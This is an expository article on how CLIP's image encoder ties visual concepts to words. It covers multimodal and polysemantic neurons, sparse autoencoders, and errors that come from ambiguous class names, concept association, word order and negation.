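In 2005 neuroscientists reported neurons in the human brain that each responded to one celebrity, such as Halle Berry, whether the viewer saw a photograph, a sketch or the written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported units in CLIP that behave in much the same way. The first example, found by looking through the images that activated it most, responds to people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". A person detector in Inception v1, an older network trained on ImageNet's labels, responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

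It takes some judgement to call this a neuron for one concept. A spider looks nothing like a man in a red and blue suit, and the two are linked mostly by a name and a logo. Training on captions would probably lead a model to group such images together.

Goh and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to work out what a neuron responds to. They collected the dataset images that activated it most. They also ran feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels to make the neuron as active as possible. They then turned English words into images of text and recorded which words affected the neuron most.

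The researchers also looked at weaker responses for a few neurons. They gathered about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees, and labelled them without seeing how active the neuron had been. More than 90% of the images that produced activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker activations. Examining only a neuron's strongest responses can therefore make it look more specific than it is.

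To estimate how common such neurons are, Goh and colleagues checked 50 from the encoder's last convolutional layer by hand. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. The sample is small, so the true share of interpretable neurons could be from 64% to 88%. The standard is also fairly generous, because a neuron counts as interpretable if a person can think of a topic that covers its images. One neuron for "morning", for example, also responds to breakfast.

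### Vision that follows the topics of text

Grounding a language model usually means connecting its words to something outside text, such as images. Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training also works in the opposite direction, which they call inverse grounding. Text models tend to learn features for broad topics. Because an image's embedding has to match its caption's, either the text encoder must lose its topic features or the image encoder must develop visual counterparts.

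The image encoder seems to develop neurons that link pictures with written words. A "yellow" neuron responds to the colour and also to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Other neurons respond to a holiday's name and decorations, or to a region's buildings, maps and city names. Some also have ethnic or religious associations.

Goh and colleagues also looked at an earlier version of CLIP that predicted the words of captions. Its features seemed much the same, so the contrastive loss probably does not create them. They did not compare CLIP with an encoder trained on the same images without captions. Gjølbye and colleagues' results for DINOv3 suggest that an encoder can learn some of the same associations from text in photographs, although they measured whole embeddings rather than single neurons.

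### Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip

One CLIP neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to both Christmas and "ass", and a third to both actors and velociraptors. An "angel" neuron responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. The city's name is the obvious connection, since California doesn't look like an angel.

Such links could arise because CLIP responds to both the meaning and the spelling of written words. Goh and colleagues compared the encoder's responses to pictures of different words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris" but also "Francis", and those of "Xbox" included "Nintendo" and "PlayStation" but also "box" and "lightbox". If a neuron responds to any word that begins with "Phil", training could also make it respond to whatever often appears with each of those words in photographs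 and captions, such as a skyline, a flag or a man's face.

Goh and colleagues offer several possible explanations. A conjoined neuron might be left over from early in training, when the encoder could not yet distinguish two words. The words might still be hard to distinguish in some conditions, such as very large lettering. Or the overlap might help the network represent more concepts than it has neurons, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis.

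An invented example with two neurons and three concepts shows how packing works. Suppose a lamp produces the activity (1, 0), a horse (0, 1) and a cake (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron responds to lamps and cakes and the second to horses and cakes, so both are polysemantic. The network can still tell the three things apart as long as they appear one at a time. A picture of a lamp beside a horse produces (1, 1), which points in the same direction as a cake, but such pictures are rare. Packing explains why one neuron would respond to several concepts that seldom appear together, but it doesn't obviously explain why the names of those concepts would share letters.

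The links may also be coincidences, which Goh and colleagues say they have not ruled out. The layer has about 2,560 neurons in the model they studied most. If 18% are polysemantic, about 460 neurons respond to several concepts each, and anyone browsing them would probably find a few pairs with similar names by chance. Goh and colleagues give examples but don't count how common such pairs are. A proper test would count how often the concepts of one neuron have similar spellings and compare that with concepts paired at random.

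### Polysemantic neurons without captions

One neuron in Inception v1 responds to both cars and the heads of cats. When Goh and colleagues used feature visualisation on it, they got a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car. They concluded that the neuron responds to two separate things, rather than to something they share, such as the slight resemblance between headlights and eyes. Inception v1 learned from ImageNet's labels, not from captions, so captions can't explain why the neuron responds to both.

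*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that features learned by contrastive training on images alone are also often highly polysemantic. So a polysemantic neuron in CLIP is not evidence that language has distorted the encoder. Captions could still affect which concepts share a neuron. To study that, researchers need a way to list a neuron's concepts without inspecting thousands of images by hand.

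### Turning a neuron into a list of words

Gandelsman and colleagues found one by looking at how a neuron affects the image's final embedding. They studied a CLIP vision transformer with 12 layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between the patches of the image, and a block of neurons then processes each patch separately.

Gandelsman and colleagues measured a neuron's "second-order effect", the part of its effect that reaches the output through later attention heads. The neuron's direct contribution to the embedding reveals very little, because it is almost the same for every image. Replacing the neuron's activity with its average and seeing how the output changes also works badly, because other neurons carry much the same information and make up for the loss.

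The calculation follows one neuron, n, for an image I. On patch i, the neuron has activity $p_i(I)$ and adds $p_i(I)\,w_n$ to the patch's vector, where $w_n$ is a fixed list of numbers. A later attention head h passes part of this on to the class token, which becomes the image's embedding. How much it passes on depends on an attention weight $a_i^h(I)$, and a fixed matrix $W_h$ transforms what it passes. The encoder's last linear map, P, then takes the result into the space that images and texts share. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the total is

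$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_h\sum_i p_i(I)\,a_i^h(I)\;P\,W_h\,w_n$$

where h runs over all heads in later layers, and i over the patches and the class token. The first two factors are numbers that depend on the image, and the rest is a fixed direction for each head. Because $\phi_n(I)$ lies in the shared space, we can compare it with the embedding of any word. The formula leaves out a neuron's influence on where the heads attend and on other neurons.

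Gandelsman and colleagues tested how much these second-order effects matter by replacing them with their averages. Doing this for all the neurons in layer 9 at once reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, whereas averaging the same neurons' overall effects left it at 52.3%. Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images.

They then approximated each neuron's effect by a single direction, $r_n$, multiplied by a number that depends on the image, plus a constant. The direction is the one along which the neuron's largest effects vary most. Using this approximation for every neuron in a layer barely changed accuracy, even though in layer 9 a single direction accounted for only 48.2% of the variation in the effects. Much of the variation left out seems to make little difference to ImageNet classification, though it could matter for other tasks.

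The last step writes the direction as a weighted sum of text embeddings:

$$r_n\approx\sum_j\gamma_{j,n}\,t_j$$

Here $t_j$ is the embedding of word j and $\gamma_{j,n}$ is its weight, which can be negative and is zero for nearly all words. The algorithm picks the word that fits the direction best, computes what remains unexplained, and repeats. With 128 words per neuron, chosen from the 30,000 most common English words, accuracy came close to its original level.

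One neuron's list includes "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". Another's includes "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour" and "cosmopolitan", presumably because a cosmopolitan is also a cocktail. You could probably approximate almost any direction with 128 words chosen from 30,000, so a strange word on a list doesn't prove that the neuron responds to it. The images are better evidence, and the first neuron has its largest effects on pictures of both boats and cars.

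Gandelsman and colleagues call that neuron polysemantic, but it may follow a topic. When they used descriptions of images instead of single words, its list included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsement, which together suggest luxury. (It also included the neck folds of a bullmastiff.)

A single direction summarizes a neuron less well in the older, convolutional versions of CLIP, the kind in which Goh and colleagues found their neurons. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, found that summarizing each neuron with one direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and that even four directions did not fully restore it. One direction was enough once they separated each neuron's effect by the attention head it passed through. For example, the path from a butterfly neuron through one attention head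 responds most to butterflies on clothing. Later parts of the network can therefore treat a neuron's concepts differently. The separation is incomplete, because they also found unrelated images among those that affected a single path most.

### Pictures that exploit the overlap

If two concepts share a neuron, a picture of one might shift CLIP's output towards the other. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to make images that fool a classifier choosing between two names, such as "dog" and "deer".

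To make pictures of dogs that CLIP would label as deer, they started from the difference between the two names' embeddings, $v=t_{deer}-t_{dog}$, which also defines the category boundary. They selected the 100 neurons whose directions lined up best with v, whether they pushed towards "deer" or away from it, and gave every word a score:

$$s_j=\sum_n\gamma_{j,n}\,(v\cdot r_n)$$

A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that push the embedding towards "deer". After removing synonyms of "deer", the team gave the top 25 words to a language model. It wrote descriptions of pictures that contained a dog and as many of the things named by those words as possible, but no deer. An image generator turned ten of the descriptions into 100 pictures. The team removed any picture that showed a deer or lacked a dog, and ran the procedure three times for each pair of names.

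They compared this method with three alternatives. One used random neurons, another used the neurons' overall effects instead of their second-order effects, and the third chose the words whose embeddings were most similar to v, without using neurons. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP.

| Picture shows | CLIP's wrong answer | Second-order effects | Overall effects | Similar words | Random neurons |
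|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| bird | frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| ship | automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ship | truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| horse | automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The random-neuron pictures also put a dog among unrelated objects but almost never fooled CLIP, so clutter alone doesn't explain the errors. The comparison with similar words is a harder test, because it uses CLIP's own embeddings to find words that favour the wrong name. The neurons have a clear advantage over similar words for dogs and deer, but an uncertain one for birds and frogs, where results varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 4.5 for the neurons and 2.9 for similar words).

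Apart from dogs and deer, more than nine in ten of the pictures failed to fool CLIP. Typographic attacks, which Goh and colleagues tried on CLIP in 2021, can succeed far more often and need only a written word. The pictures are more useful as a check on the word lists, because meaningless lists would not have helped to find them. But they don't show that spelling or captions joined the concepts.

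### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a network's activity at some layer and rewrites it as a list of features, usually a much longer list than the original, with only a few features active for each image. In a simple version, activity x becomes features f, and the features then have to reproduce x:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,f+b$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, while the matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ and the offsets b and c come from training. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one feature stands for. Training minimises

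$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k |f_k|$$

The first term is the error in reproducing x. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K most active features.

Suppose the SAE has learned a feature for each object in the example with the lamp, the horse and the cake. It could rewrite the activity (0.71, 0.71) as 0.71 of a lamp plus 0.71 of a horse, for a total penalty of 1.42, or as one cake, for a penalty of 1. The cake has the lower penalty and is correct. But for a picture that contains both a lamp and a horse, with activity (1, 1), the correct answer has a penalty of 2 and "1.41 cakes" has a penalty of 1.41, so the SAE reports a cake. An SAE can separate concepts that share neurons, but it relies on the same assumption as the packing, that a picture contains few of them at once.

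In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works for CLIP. They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, measured with DINOv2, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. A unit that responds only to koalas scores close to 1. The researchers also asked 71 people which of two sets of images looked more focused on a single thing, and their answers agreed with the score 79% of the time.

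The best original unit in each tested layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Part of this gap probably comes from how the score is calculated. The original units are at least slightly active for almost every image, so nearly all pairs count towards their score, whereas most SAE features are at zero for most images.

This result need not conflict with Goh and colleagues' finding that 76% of neurons were interpretable, because the two studies examined different kinds of units. Goh and colleagues examined units at the end of a convolutional network, each of which passes through its own ReLU. Pach and colleagues examined the individual numbers in a transformer's class token, which don't each pass through such a threshold, so there is less reason to expect any one of them to match a concept.

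SAE features also leave out some of what CLIP represents. With up to 20 active features per image, the SAE reproduced 66.8% of the variation in CLIP's activity, and with only one, it reproduced 31.3%.

An SAE lets researchers change a single feature and see the effect. Pach and colleagues placed one between LLaVA's image encoder and its language model. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a love poem and increased a "pencil" feature. The poem mentioned qualities of pencils and, at higher settings, was entirely about pencils. Reducing a "knife" feature made LLaVA stop mentioning the knives in a photograph, but it still described the strawberries beside them. The picture, prompt and language model stayed the same in each test, so changing the encoder's output was enough to change LLaVA's response to the image.

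### How far to trust the features

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) later got less encouraging results. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, they trained three types of SAE on patches from three encoders: a vision transformer (ViT), DINOv2 and the caption-trained SigLIP. The SAEs reproduced at least 89% of the variation in every case, but their features still looked polysemantic for all three encoders.

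Besides the score that Pach and colleagues used, they tried one that depends on descriptions. A captioning model describes each sixteenth of an image. A language model uses these descriptions for five images that activate a feature to guess what the feature responds to, then predicts its activity on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Its average was at most 0.44 for every combination of SAE, encoder and dataset.

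On the image-similarity score, SigLIP's features came last of the three encoders in every comparison, but on the description score they came first with one type of SAE and last with another. These results can't settle whether captions make an encoder's features more mixed. The description score also favours things that are easy to put into words. A feature that responds consistently to a texture with no common name would score badly, because the captions would probably leave the texture out.

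*Sparse CLIP* (2026) makes CLIP's embeddings sparse during training instead of adding an SAE afterwards. The resulting features apply to both images and text, and the model performs about as well as an ordinary CLIP. This may make CLIP easier to inspect, but the captions still influence which features it learns.

### Features that seem to come from captions

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used SAEs to look for concepts that CLIP has and DINOv2 lacks. They found a CLIP feature that responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, to the Brazilian flag and to the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. The closest DINOv2 feature responded to the same Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP feature responds to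 crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. DINOv2 had several features for different parts of these scenes, such as crumpled metal, but none for crashes in general.

Inverse grounding predicts this, since "Brazil" and "accident" are topics in captions but neither has a single look. But the evidence is a handful of features that Stevens and colleagues judged by eye, and the two encoders also learned from different images. DINOv2 may also be a poor stand-in for caption-free training in general, because Gjølbye and colleagues found far weaker links between related words in it than in its successor, DINOv3. Repeating the search in DINOv3 would better test whether such features require captions.

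In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the last layer of several CLIP models to find out which features cause wrong answers. For one model, 17,455 features were active often enough to study, and most of them responded to images with little visible in common. The most strongly active features were easier to interpret.

Dreyer and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributes to the match between an image and a class name, by multiplying the feature's activity by the effect that a small change in it has on the match. For each ImageNet class, they recorded each feature's usual contribution in images of that class. They then looked at images of other things that still matched the name well, and flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level.

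Dreyer and colleagues checked the flagged features by hand and counted 232 recurring failures. Writing in the image accounted for 21, and misleading visual associations for 57. The other 154, about two thirds, involved class names that were ambiguous, such as "crane", or that combined several words, such as "Egyptian cat". A feature that responds only to construction cranes can cause such an error without being polysemantic, because the ambiguity is in the class name.

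## Errors that come from class names

Lexical bias is an error in visual judgement that comes from the form, senses or associations of a word. Zero-shot classification allows a fairly exact test for it. Take a photograph x of something in class A, which the label set calls w, and a competing class B. The error is lexical if

$$x\cdot t_w<x\cdot t_B\quad\text{but}\quad x\cdot t_{w'}>x\cdot t_B$$

for some other name w′ that means A just as well. The photograph, the image encoder and B's name are the same in both comparisons, so only the wording of A's name can explain the different answers. If no reasonable name for A wins, the image encoder may not separate the two classes well enough. Someone still has to judge whether w′ really means the same thing as w, which is hard when w is ambiguous.

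| Form | Example | How the words mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Several senses | "crane" (bird or machine), "boxer" (dog or athlete) | The embedding mixes the intended sense with another |
| Compound noun | "Egyptian cat" | A picture can match one word without showing the whole thing |
| Missing broader class | "tusker" on a list with "Asian elephant" | The competing name contains a common word that fits the picture |
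| Associated words | "purple", for a lemon beside an eggplant | The colour word matches another object in the picture |

Changing the class name doesn't fully test errors involving associated words, because these errors come from something else in the picture. Researchers study them by changing the picture instead.

### A crane that loses to a heron

In an invented example, the bird sense of "crane" points along (1, 0) and the machine sense along (0, 1). A text encoder trained on both senses equally often might place the word halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71). The image encoder correctly places a photograph of the bird at (1, 0), but the photograph's similarity to "crane" is only 0.71. Its similarity to "heron", at (0.90, 0.44), is 0.90, so the model labels it a heron. Renaming the class "crane bird", at (0.95, 0.31), raises the similarity to 0.95, and the model then labels the photograph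 correctly.

| Class name | Embedding | Similarity to the bird | Similarity to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| crane | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| heron | (0.90, 0.44) | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| crane bird | (0.95, 0.31) | 0.95 | 0.31 |

(With only two dimensions, "heron" has to share some of the machine's direction to differ from the crane. Real embeddings have room for other differences.)

If a class name blends two senses evenly and those senses are at right angles, its similarity to a photograph that purely matches either sense can't exceed 0.71, so any competing name within 45 degrees of the photograph scores higher. An uneven blend lowers the score for the rarer sense further. If the machine sense of "crane" has three times the weight of the bird sense, the name moves to (0.32, 0.95), and its similarity to the bird falls to 0.32.

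Earlier work gives some support to treating a word as a blend of meanings. Arora and colleagues found that the embedding of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of its senses, and White and Cotterell describe CLIP's treatment of such words in the same way (both cited in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025). But CLIP's text encoder processes a whole phrase, so neighbouring words can shift the blend, as "bird" does here.

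### ImageNet's names

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to broader and narrower ones. A network trained on ImageNet's labels treats each class as a number, so an ambiguous name causes errors only when someone uses the names to classify images.

Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019) reported this problem before CLIP existed, in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*. Their models matched images to word embeddings learned from text alone, and the paper tested them on the full ImageNet, which has more than 21,000 classes. Half of the words that name these classes also name another concept in WordNet. "Cairn", for example, is both a pile of stones and a breed of dog. In comparisons between groups of 100 classes, accuracy was much higher for classes named by a word's main sense than for those named by a secondary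 sense, as expected from the uneven blend. A simple model was also less accurate on groups with rarer names. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with how often a group's names appeared in Wikipedia.

CLIP learned its names from captions, but similar faults remained. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, found that CLIP's top match for an ImageNet photograph was correct 64.2% of the time, while the correct class was among its top five matches 89.4% of the time. They looked through the 12,605 photographs, a quarter of the test set, where the correct class was in the top five but not first, to find out why CLIP had ranked another class higher.

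The name "tusker" lacks the word "elephant", and CLIP assigned 96% of tusker photographs to other elephant classes, such as "Asian elephant". It labelled many hot-air balloons "airship", because "balloon" covers several kinds of object that don't look much alike. It also labelled 91% of screws "metal nail", which Ge and colleagues attribute to the word "metal" appearing in only one of the two names. The class name "fig" had the highest average similarity across all images. They guess that captions often use "fig" as short for "figure", which would link the word to illustrations of every kind.

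Some of these errors come from ImageNet rather than CLIP. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that an Indian or African elephant can also be a tusker, and ImageNet has classes for all three. "Asian elephant" may therefore correctly describe many photographs that were counted as mistakes. ImageNet also has two classes that WordNet calls "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If both classes use that name alone, $t_A=t_B$, so $x\cdot(t_A-t_B)$ is zero for every photograph and there is no boundary between the classes.

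Other names do not match their pictures well. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's pictures for it show sunglasses, which already have their own class. "Tiger cat" should mean a striped domestic cat, but the class also contains wild cats and many tigers. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, labelled 57.2% of the class's training images "tabby", 23.8% "tiger" and only 6.9% "tiger cat". Kisel and colleagues think the "tiger" labels are mostly right. Laptops and notebooks also have separate classes, although most people now use the words interchangeably. OpenCLIP labelled 44.6% of the "laptop" images "notebook" and 35.8% "laptop".

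Kisel and colleagues listed 151 classes that overlap with others. OpenCLIP classified 73.5% of the test images in these classes correctly, compared with 86.6% in the other classes. Naming faults, wrong labels and pictures that contain several objects all contribute to this difference, so it does not measure lexical bias alone.

### Class names compared with trained classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find 232 recurring failures, then used those failures to compare classification by class name with classifiers fitted to labelled examples. Words with several senses accounted for 76 of the failures and compound nouns for 78. The others involved misleading visual associations or text in the image.

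For each failure, the researchers measured how well a classifier separated real pictures of the class from the pictures that had wrongly matched its name. Larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones but still made these errors. The improvement may look bigger than it is, because the researchers chose pictures that one medium-sized model got wrong, and any other model would probably do somewhat better on them.

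Classifiers fitted to image embeddings did much better than class names on the ambiguous words, presumably because labelled photographs of cranes show which kind of crane is meant. Class names did better on misleading visual associations. A fitted classifier can use anything that happens to separate the classes in its training photographs, including the background. A name's embedding comes from captions of many different pictures, so it is less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one dataset.

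Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier on the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images to tell melanoma from other skin lesions, and found that it treated a red tint as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. Varying the amount of red in the embeddings during training reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from about 21 percentage points to about 5. Replacing class names with labelled examples can therefore remove an ambiguity but introduce a different error, which may be harder to notice because no word indicates it.

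### Purple lemons

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP a picture of a lemon beside an eggplant and used it to choose the lemon's colour. CLIP chose purple. When the text leaves out something in the picture, CLIP favours a word associated with what was left out, a tendency they call Concept Association Bias.

A test of the bias used 494 pictures, each showing two different fruits or vegetables side by side. CLIP had to complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. When a picture showed only one object, CLIP was right 92.9% of the time. With two objects, it was right 1.1% of the time and gave the other object's colour 93.2% of the time.

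The geometry of the crane example can explain this. If (1, 0) stands for lemons and anything yellow, and (0, 1) for eggplants and anything purple, then a picture of a lemon and an eggplant is at (0.71, 0.71). "Yellow lemon" stays at (1, 0), because lemons are already yellow, and its similarity to the picture is 0.71. "Purple lemon" is at (0.71, 0.71), so its similarity is 1, even though there is no purple lemon in the picture.

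If this explanation is right, the bias should disappear when the colours are unrelated to the objects. Yamada and colleagues generated pictures such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant. CLIP named the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time, close to an even split. So CLIP doesn't connect a colour to its object in either case. The association explains why it was nearly always wrong about naturally coloured fruit, rather than about half the time.

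The bias also appeared with parts of objects, such as a cat's tail or a car's wheels. Making CLIP's image encoder larger hardly changed it. It differed greatly between kinds of model, though:

| Model | One object: correct | Two objects: correct | Two objects: the other's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.9% | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| BLIP-2, contrastive matching | 84.4% | 13.8% | 84.0% |
| BLIP-2, caption writing | 77.5% | 35.9% | 55.8% |
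| BLIP-2 with the language model FlanT5 | 98.4% | 60.4% | 37.7% |
| OFA | 87.9% | 85.5% | 7.8% |

BLIP-2 learned from both a contrastive loss and caption writing, while OFA learned only by predicting the next token of its output. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the bias shrinks when a model processes image and text together instead of encoding them separately and comparing the embeddings. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table alone can't establish this.

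Adding a network that combined CLIP's image and text embeddings, and training it on questions about pictures, raised accuracy on naturally coloured fruit from 1.1% to 35.2%. On unnaturally coloured fruit, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 21.6%, and the most common mistake was to name a colour that wasn't in the picture. The new network had apparently learned what colour lemons usually are, which helps only when the lemon in the picture is the usual colour. A different model with much more joint training on images and text reached 57.4% on the unnatural colours.

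Colour can also mislead a model when an image contains only one object. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that when CLIP was given pictures of fruit in unusual colours, it often chose the fruit name that matched the colour instead of the shape.

### Phrases as bags of words

A model that treats a phrase as a bag of words gives "chestnut horse" and "horse chestnut" nearly the same embedding, though one is an animal and the other a tree. This would help explain why so many of the failures Dreyer and colleagues found involved compound nouns.

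Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested word order on a large scale in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. In one test, a model had to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so guessing would score 50%. CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations such as "behind" and 61% on verbs. It scored 62% when the two captions swapped the adjectives of two objects. Another model, BLIP, scored 88% on the adjectives, but only 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs.

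Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the models' poor handling of word order to the contrastive loss, since a batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order. A model can therefore do well in training without using word order. To check this, they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard datasets, and most models found the matching pictures almost as well as before. When they added shuffled captions to the batches as wrong answers, along with pictures that closely resembled each other, scores on their tests improved considerably.

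A model may improve its score on these tests without connecting the words to the picture. According to *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023), language models that never saw the pictures did as well as models that did, or better. Many wrong captions are implausible, such as one in which grass eats a horse, or ungrammatical because their words were shuffled, so a model can often choose the right caption from the text alone. Because this flaw can inflate scores, CLIP's low scores are more striking.

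As the earlier experiment with coloured shapes suggested, much of the failure may come from how CLIP matches an image's embedding with the words, not from the embedding itself.

### "No" as a class name

Some label sets need a class for the absence of something, such as "construction site with no barriers" or "no sign of pneumonia". A model that treats class names as bags of words handles these badly, because the name still contains the word for the thing that should be absent.

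Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, had CLIP-type models choose among four descriptions of a picture. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description said what the picture included, and 3% of the time when it said what the picture did not include. Guessing would give 25%. A model can do worse than chance if it ignores "not". Given a photograph of a dog, it would choose "This image does not include a dog" over the correct "This image does not include a cat", because the first sentence mentions the dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models did choose sentences that denied the presence of something visible.

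An image encoder with 632 million parameters gave no better results than one with 86 million, and SigLIP did no better than CLIP. Two medical models had to decide whether a chest X-ray showed a cloudy area in the lung. Their accuracy was 16 and 33 percentage points lower when one of the two answers contained "not" than when both answers named a condition.

The cause may be a lack of examples, because captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 30 million captions that mentioned absent objects and trained CLIP further on them. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, whereas further training on the original captions lowered it to 34.7%. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training raised accuracy to 54.4%, but CLIP's score for finding pictures from ordinary captions was then 54.2%, compared with 58.5% after training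 on the new captions alone.

Searches that include a negation improved too, but this is weaker evidence. The right picture was among CLIP's top five results 48.0% of the time before the extra training and 57.8% afterwards. Training on the original captions alone raised the figure to 54.5%, so about two thirds of the gain had nothing to do with negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) also argue that search results can't reliably show whether a model has understood a negation.

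They also found a direction in CLIP's embedding space that corresponds to negation. Shifting embeddings along this direction while the model is in use makes CLIP handle "no" better without further training. *Not Just What's There* (2026) also avoids retraining. CLIP's text embeddings for "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" are close together but still distinguishable, so the method extracts the negated concept and lowers the score of images that match it. In both cases, CLIP's text encoder seems to encode negation only weakly, and negation has little effect on the ordinary similarity score.

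VLMs that answer in words have a better starting point with negation, because their language models were trained on far more text containing it. Sammani and colleagues consider them very good at simple yes-or-no questions about a picture. The 20 VLMs tested in *NegVQA* (2025) did worse on negated questions, with accuracy first falling and then rising as model size increased. This pattern suggests that small models' results are a poor guide to how the largest current models perform.

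### Two senses in one picture

Ambiguous words can also cause trouble in image generators, which turn a description into a picture. Kaskov and colleagues studied 11 diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by text. They gave each model 171 homonyms (words with the same spelling and unrelated meanings), one word at a time, and generated 50 pictures per word. People then judged which senses appeared in each picture.

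About 5% of the pictures showed more than one meaning of the word. Given "bat", "cricket" or "palm", a model may draw both meanings in the same scene, which a person would be unlikely to do. The rate did not depend on model size. A blended embedding makes such pictures possible, but the low rate shows that a generator usually draws only one meaning. That meaning may also come from a name that resembles the word, as when "bat" produced Batman.

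Many systems translate a request into English before generating a picture, which can make an unambiguous word ambiguous. The Russian word for a romantic meeting becomes "date", for example, and the user may get a picture of the fruit. Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 meanings that translate into 17 English words, and the generator drew an unintended meaning in half of the pictures. This is about the error rate one would expect if translation had removed all information about which meaning was intended. A generator that always drew the same sense of each English word would be wrong for 20 of the 37 meanings, or 54%.

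When a language model expanded the Russian request into a fuller description before translation, wrong meanings fell from 50% to 22%, and pictures with several meanings fell from 16.5% to 8.9%. Expanding single English words made less difference. Human raters found that the rate of double meanings fell only from 5.5% to 5.0%. An automatic judge put the drop at 9.6% to 5.7%, but its verdicts agreed poorly with people's, so the smaller drop is more believable. The English expansion also starts with less information, because a lone homonym doesn't tell the language model which sense the user wants.

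### Better names, and their limits

Renaming a class is the easiest fix, and it can greatly improve accuracy. In ImageNet, "sorrel" means a reddish-brown horse, but the word more often refers to a plant. OpenCLIP recognised none of the test images under that name and 98% of them under "common sorrel horse", the name in OpenAI's revised list for CLIP. Accuracy on "bluetick", a breed of dog, rose from 0% to 78% when the class was renamed "Bluetick Coonhound". These two classes are among the five that gained most from OpenAI's list, so their gains are not typical.

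Kisel and colleagues improved some of OpenAI's class names further. Changing "coffeemaker" to "coffeepot" raised accuracy on that class from 48% to 84%. It also raised accuracy on "espresso machine" from 50% to 72%, although that name did not change. The boundary between two classes depends on both names, so a bad name for one class can lead the model to assign it pictures that belong to a similar class.

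The new class names came from trial and error, which can adapt a list to flaws in the test set. Renaming "canoe" as "kayak" raised accuracy on that class from 48% to 100% because every test image in it shows a kayak. The new name describes these images correctly, but it would be wrong for a user who wanted to find canoes.

Adding words to a class name helps only if they clarify its meaning. Dreyer and colleagues tested two additions on their failure cases, measuring how well CLIP separated real examples from misleading ones on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the synonyms that ImageNet lists after each name raised the score by 0.135 for words with several senses and by 0.060 for compound nouns. Putting the name into a general sentence such as "an image of a crane" made no clear difference to either. A sentence with the right context can help more. *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity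 and Vision* (2026), a review of methods for matching ambiguous words to pictures, gives the examples "A photo of a bat used in sports" and "A bat hanging upside down", but choosing between them requires knowing which kind of bat the class contains.

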